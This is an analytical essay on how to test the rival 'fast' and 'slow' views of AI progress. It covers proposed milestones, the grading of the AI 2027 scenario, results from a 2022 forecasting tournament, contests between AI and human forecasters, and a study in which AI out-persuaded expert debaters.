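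The early arrival of such an assistant would be strong evidence against Narayanan's view, but its absence would be only weak evidence against Cotra's. She worries that AI companies will concentrate on using AI to speed up research on AI and hardware, and will put off building a great personal assistant because it will be much easier afterwards.

### Spread through the economy

Statistics on productivity, employment and how firms use AI should be the most direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual effects. But the *AI 2027* group also expects AI to spread fairly gradually until Strong AGI is close, so slow adoption in the next few years would fit both views. A sudden acceleration across many industries would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's.

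AI usage figures can rise quickly without settling much. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of software developers used AI tools every day, and a report from Google's parent company that AI generated half of Google's new code. Neither figure shows how much the work had changed. A commenter at Second Thoughts argued that stories about firms struggling to adopt AI should count for little compared with the extraordinary growth in AI revenue. Revenue measures willingness to pay better than a survey does, but it can't show how widely AI has spread, because a few industries that use it heavily could supply most of the money.

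Narayanan favours "uplift studies", which give some people access to a tool and compare them with people who don't have it. These can detect a productivity gain long before it shows up in national statistics. If AI let people work 50% faster on tasks that make up 10% of all working time, output per hour would rise by only about 3.4%, or less than 0.7% a year over five years. That would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in productivity growth.

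Employment can also stay steady while AI takes over a lot of work. Narayanan describes jobs as bundles of tasks, and expects employers to redefine them around whatever AI can't yet do. The work that a milestone measures can shift in the same way. Newman proposed tracking what share of real problems on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, is solved by AI rather than people. Cotra pointed out that once AI can solve one type of problem, people will use it for all problems of that type, leaving only those it can't solve. The test would keep getting harder as AI improved. A fixed set of old problems would avoid this, but it would gradually stop resembling the problems programmers face, and developers might train AI on the answers.

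Cotra thought that Narayanan was asking when AI would replace people in every job, which depends on the slowest adopters, such as medicine and law, while she was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. An average for the whole economy is little help in answering her question, so a useful set of diffusion forecasts would include separate figures for the fastest adopters, especially AI companies.

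### From training to real work

Narayanan also discussed with Cotra his view that AI has to learn much of its work from real-world feedback. Cotra thinks training on games, code and simulations might carry over to real tasks. For example, after ten million attempts at various video games, an AI system might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. If so, collecting real-world data would cause much less delay.

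Narayanan agreed that this was worth watching. He said significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. The most persuasive experiments would be those in which developers worked mostly in a laboratory to produce a real-world skill, such as driving, or talking to a client and drafting an effective legal complaint.

Testing this from outside is difficult because one has to know what the AI has already learned. Cotra had looked for a good benchmark and hadn't found one. Narayanan suggested giving an AI system a phrasebook for a language missing from its training data. Cotra knew of a similar study but found it unsatisfying because the test didn't require real fluency. Narayanan agreed that they would want to see human-level fluency.

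A reader of the joint essay in Asterisk suggested a more practical measure, the number of examples AI needs to learn a task. The reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought AI was very unlikely to learn complex travel booking from 10 examples rather than 10,000. Testers could choose several unfamiliar jobs, give an AI system 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of each, and record how well it did. The developers would have to let someone check the training data. If the number of examples needed for reliable work fell quickly from one generation of AI to the next, Narayanan would have a reason to update his view well before AI had spread through the economy.

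The evidence on transfer is mixed so far. Kirgis and colleagues contrast the failed research papers with the successful iPhone app, and also note that agents are much better at reproducing published research than they were two years earlier. These results suggest that skill at checkable work has not fully carried over to work that requires judgement. They don't show how quickly the gap is closing, so the team plans to repeat its shadow evaluations regularly.

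### Lists of questions

Another approach is to write many questions and see which turn out to be useful. Arb Research released *AI safety forecasting questions*, the list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, in December 2023. It combines ordinary forecasting questions with research projects and suggestions for collecting data. *Long list of AI questions*, another posting of the list, notes that more of the questions would suit Manifold, which accepts almost anything, than Metaculus, which requires explicit and rigorous rules.

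Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024) is a series of 20 questions, most of them based on Arb's list. It covers subjects such as the most advanced models, AI companies' safety teams and the EU's AI Act, and runs until January 2048. The aim was to improve forecasts of AI progress, not to find questions that separate the two camps.

Narayanan told Cotra that precise yes-or-no questions are often too narrow. He would prefer to set out what each worldview predicts for a collection of indicators, gather the data, and have people judge which worldview fits better. This would capture more of the disagreement, but the judges' own worldviews could influence their judgments. The two sides would need to agree on the judges and the indicators before seeing the data.

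The shadow evaluations are a step towards the metrics promised in the joint essay. They came from CRUX, which Kapoor and colleagues launched to run open-world evaluations. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were again not co-authors, but Kapoor and Narayanan have since said they would like "adversarial collaborators" in the core team. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, the think tank where Newman works, is also looking for informative milestones through a project called AI Watersheds.

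### Early or informative

The milestones that arrive first tend to be the ones that both sides expect. Take the earlier forecasters A and B, who give a break in the trend within three years chances of 34% and 6.7%. Suppose they consider three milestones with that deadline:

- A high benchmark score has a 90% chance if the trend continues and 99% if the break comes. A's forecast is 93% and B's is 91%.
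- An AI-written paper that expert graders accept has a 30% chance if the trend continues and 90% if the break comes. A's forecast is 50% and B's is 34%.
- The full automation of AI research is the break itself, so their forecasts for it are the same as for the break.

If A's probabilities are right, the expected evidence is about 0.006 bits from the benchmark question, 0.08 from the paper question and 0.47 from the full automation question. To expect odds of 10 to 1 in A's favor, an onlooker would need roughly 600 independent questions like the benchmark one, 40 like the paper one or 7 like the full automation one. But full automation might leave almost no time to prepare, while the benchmark might leave years.

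A strict milestone can also hide progress until late. Suppose a research paper has to meet 20 independent conditions. If an AI system meets each condition 90% of the time, only 12% of its papers will meet all of them. If it meets each one 99% of the time, 82% of its papers will. The share of conditions met would show progress earlier than the number of perfect papers, but both camps could easily expect that share to rise.

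The trade-off is less severe when the camps disagree about something that is already happening, such as how much real-world data AI needs to learn a job. Laboratory demonstrations can test this before anyone sells a product, and data from inside AI companies can show changes before they affect the rest of the economy. But Cotra thinks AI's uneven abilities might even out all at once, when companies achieve a truly general system. If she is right, this evidence too could look unremarkable until shortly before the change.

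| Area | Fast view expects | Slow view expects | What could change a mind | When it would show | Can people agree on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks | Doublings get faster | Longer tasks, with limited relevance to jobs | A slowdown, for the fast side | Every year, but with similar forecasts before a break | Yes, if they fix the scoring and have long enough tasks |
| AI companies' own metrics | AI takes over all research | Important bottlenecks remain | AI gaining wide authority, for Narayanan | Often late, but before outside effects | Only with access to company data |
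| Shadow evaluations | AI gains research judgement soon | Judgement or another bottleneck holds research back | Repeated success or failure, for either side in part | Possibly before full automation | Mostly, through expert grades, but samples are small |
| Everyday assistant | Reliable within 5 to 10 years | Reliable much later | Early success, for Narayanan | Possibly early, through a costly demonstration | Yes, if they agree on errands and error rates |
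| Spread through the economy | Gradual, then sudden | Gradual, over decades | A sudden acceleration, for the slow side | Late | Partly, because "use" has many meanings |
| Transfer to real work | Training in simulations carries over | AI must learn much of it on the job | Real skills learned in a laboratory, for Narayanan | Possibly early | Only if they know what the AI trained on |

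## What have the questions resolved so far shown?

The largest scored set of AI forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near term well hold similar views to one another about the long term. If so, accuracy on short-run questions might be a guide to whose long-run forecasts to trust.

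### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later happened. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was the gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

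| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Bayes factor in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more than the experts. Rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are not independent. If they count as one question, they favour the experts' probabilities by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the factors for each result, as if they were independent, would give about 65 to 1.

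The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

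FRI found that the correlations between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and their forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because the accuracy score combines questions on different subjects, and someone can be right about the price of hydrogen for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

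Expecting little change was also a good strategy on these questions. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a participant could score well without any view on whether a structural break was coming.

One of the questions due in 2030 may give better evidence of which group is right, though its answer depends on one man's judgement. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of 9 if he does, and towards the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1 if he doesn't.

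### Later surprises

The 2022 forecasters underestimated AI progress, but later errors went both ways. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey described earlier expected the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Someone who expected fast technical progress and slow commercial uptake would have been wrong on both counts, though neither error is much evidence about the 2030s.

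Forecasts for 2026 went out of date quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for AI's time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too low. Some months later, the forecaster decided that the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had also failed, but then checked and found the case more ambiguous.

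### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each quantity a "pace of progress", where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and had reached $500 billion by October. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June. The rise took two or three months in the scenario and about six in reality, so the actual pace was between a third and a half of the predicted one. The graders put it at 44%, according to a comment at Second Thoughts. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The average for the two was 80%, well above the figure for valuation and below the one for revenue.

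Across all the categories, the graders estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They then applied this pace to the scenario's takeoff, which runs from the automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027 and its end to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the graders estimated that the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

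The answer depends a good deal on the averaging method. Of the 15 individual predictions, 7 concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. If each prediction gets equal weight, the median pace is 84% and the takeoff would begin in about May 2027. The lowest of the category averages, 58%, would put it in April 2028. The graders preferred the category averages because they consider computing power less informative than abilities. This choice made their scenario look worse, which is evidence of their good faith.

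The graph of time horizons that the AI Futures Project first published contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times the forecast pace when measured against that graph, but 1.04 times when measured against a central run of the model behind it. Critics and supporters of the forecast could therefore each cite a figure that favors their view.

*AI 2027* also got a low grade for its forecast of how much AI would speed up AI software research, more because its starting point was too high than because the speedup grew slowly during 2025. It had assumed that the speedup was already noticeable in early 2025. METR then ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project later said that it had lowered its estimate for early 2025, and that its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early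 2025.

The qualitative grades depend more on judgment. The graders judged that AI agents had been impressive but unreliable and had struggled to find wide use, as forecast. They admitted that one prediction was easy because it was already true when they published it. They had wrongly expected rival companies to trail the leader by three to nine months, when the real gap looked more like zero to two. One reader gave the prediction that models would be "frequently" updated a B or B-minus, and complained that the scenario had never specified how often.

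Forecasters can use this kind of grading to decide whether to move their dates, but not to test whether their view is better than Narayanan and Kapoor's, because Narayanan and Kapoor gave no rival numbers for the same quantities. A forecaster with the slow view could also expect higher revenue and longer time horizons, so even a pace of exactly 1 would have left most of the dispute unresolved.

The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 bear more directly on the disagreement. By then, a leading company has annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that speedup, although it compares two periods rather than research with and without AI. Even so, the graders guessed that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

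### Have the benchmarks saturated?

In Asterisk, the two camps jointly forecast that AI might saturate the main capability benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 is well ahead of that schedule. Ten months after the essay, GPT-6 Astra almost reached the maximum score, though only with the more helpful of its two harnesses. But the essay's question was whether AI would outscore the best humans, which is a higher standard than the test's baseline of ordinary players.

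The flaws in SWE-bench Verified matter less here than they would for a forecast of a particular score. In the essay's hypothetical comparison, a human expert attempts the same problem and is marked by the benchmark's rules. A faulty test that rejects correct solutions would then penalise the human too, so AI could win with a score well below 100%.

The two camps made the forecast together, so neither can claim it as a success for its own view. The forecast also couldn't have failed outright, because the essay only calls saturation "possible", and a possible event may not happen. In 2022, superforecasters' and experts' forecasts on a question about MMLU differed by a factor of more than three. By late 2025, people who disagreed far more about the future of AI than those two groups did expected the same result on the same kind of test.

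What happens after AI saturates a benchmark could be more informative. RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, is one of the benchmarks the *AI 2027* group takes most seriously. If AI saturated it in 2027 and people were still doing most AI research in 2035, the group's interpretation of the benchmark would look wrong. If AI took over most of that research soon after saturating RE-Bench, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor.

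### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents did not share their two predictions, on forecasting and persuasion. The first was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy, because the events are partly random and most of the remaining error is therefore irreducible. In a later defence in AI as Normal Technology, they added that forecasting is unlike chess, where huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage.

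Scott Alexander accepted this as a test. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he had thought about it longer than any of their other predictions without finding a decisive refutation. If AI levelled off near the best humans, he would take more seriously the idea that it might also do so in research and persuasion, but if it went far beyond them, he would expect the same elsewhere. He thought the answer should be fairly clear within a year and decisive after two.

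The prediction was holding at the start of 2026. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters still beat AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The professionals' team had won every comparison with a team of bots by the time *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) appeared.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions, such as who would win an election in Nepal or whether the United States would attack Iran. In spring, humans took the first two places and an AI built by the start-up Preseen came third. During the summer contest, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a bot would win at 15%. A bot won on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

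A single cup involves a lot of luck, so a real but modest advantage would take time to detect. Partway through the summer, only two of the ten leading humans from spring were in the top ten again, and Preseen's spring entry had dropped to about fortieth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander estimates that when a market put an event at 50% and it happened, the best possible AI might on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on which past advance is used as a guide.

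An example of the smallest of these is an AI that said 64% on half of such questions and 36% on the rest, and had the right probability each time. It would average 54% on the events that happened and gain about 0.057 bits per question against a rival who always said 50%. An onlooker would need around 58 independent questions to expect odds of 10 to 1, slightly more than one cup provides.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing comparison of AI and superforecasters, provides a larger body of evidence. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the two were probably level. Good Judgment, which offers superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that some of the questions were about football goals and monthly temperatures, not the novel geopolitical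 problems its clients bring.

Some ForecastBench questions also come with a market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether entrants had improved on the price they received. By 11 August, none of the 527 entrants had clearly done so after allowing for the number of tests, though the superforecasters' median was one of two that came close. A forecaster could therefore get a very good score on those questions by staying near the price, so such a score is little evidence of the forecaster's own judgement.

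"Parity" also fits the prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform people. Most of these contests are between individuals, while Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* stresses that its superforecasters work in teams and that Metaculus' professionals are a different group. Good Judgment has invited the leading AI companies to a proper contest but has not yet received a response.

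Rewording the prediction can change how it resolves. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform "most trained humans" working without AI assistance. AI could pass that test and still lose to a good team with software, so passing it would not refute the original prediction.

There is more reason to doubt their reasoning than the prediction itself. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a writer who works with Preseen, argues that AI's main advantage is speed, since it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If that is right, large amounts of computation do help in forecasting, though perhaps less than in chess.

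Even a clear answer would not persuade everyone. Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will at best become slightly better than people at forecasting. A study he co-wrote had found that prediction markets barely beat simple statistical models on sports and film revenues. But he expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things, and he compares the test to asking whether AI can beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He would therefore not change his mind about AI's other abilities if Narayanan and Kapoor proved right about forecasting.

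### Can AI out-persuade them?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political.

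| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

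The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better after this coaching, but the improvement was small enough to be chance.

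AI lost its lead in persuasion and tied with the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

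These results contradict a broad version of the prediction, that AI can't be much better at persuasion than trained people. They also weaken the argument behind it, that human limits matter little in such tasks, because typing speed, a human limit, mattered a great deal. But agreeing with a policy is not an action, and it needn't be against anyone's interest.

The fourth experiment did measure an action. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Donors gave up money, but most people wouldn't call giving a few pence to a good cause acting against their self-interest. Handing over their savings to a fraudster would count, but researchers can't ethically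 test whether an AI could persuade people to do that.

Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated their views on policy five to ten months after the conversation. Among this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, which left the AI 1.5 points ahead. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

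People who worry about AI manipulation can cite the lead over world champions, while those who don't can cite how much it had shrunk by September. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to get people into 14-minute text conversations outside a paid study, which is the kind of obstacle to deployment that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

### Who changed their mind?

In all of these cases, surprises about what AI can do have changed forecasts of its abilities and their dates more than they have changed beliefs about the consequences. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025 and shortened them in 2026, but it still expects the automation of AI research to lead to an intelligence explosion. For people who hold that view, earlier automation means earlier consequences, but moving the date doesn't bring them closer to agreeing with someone who thinks the consequences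 will be slow anyway.

Telling the Future changed position more visibly. In 2025 it argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later it argued that they were close, partly because AI had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. But it now suggests that working out how decision-makers should use accurate forecasts may be the harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor would say something similar about any new ability.

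Narayanan and Kapoor have revised a belief about adoption, though not because AI gained a new ability. They had dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias. In AI as Normal Technology, they said they had been wrong to dismiss it, because companies now release new abilities to everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They concluded that this had probably sped up the spread of AI only slightly.

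The clearest counterexamples are readers who seem to have moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view after GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, but readers who had expected rapid effects because of rapid progress had good reason to change their minds.

Alexander gives an example of the opposite. After concluding that AI forecasters were about as good as the best humans, he had two of them estimate the chance that the United States and China would agree to a verified treaty to slow AI down. His movement had recently committed much of its money and energy to this cause. The forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably too unusual for the AI forecasters to judge well, and remarked that he had rejected their advice the first time it really challenged his worldview.
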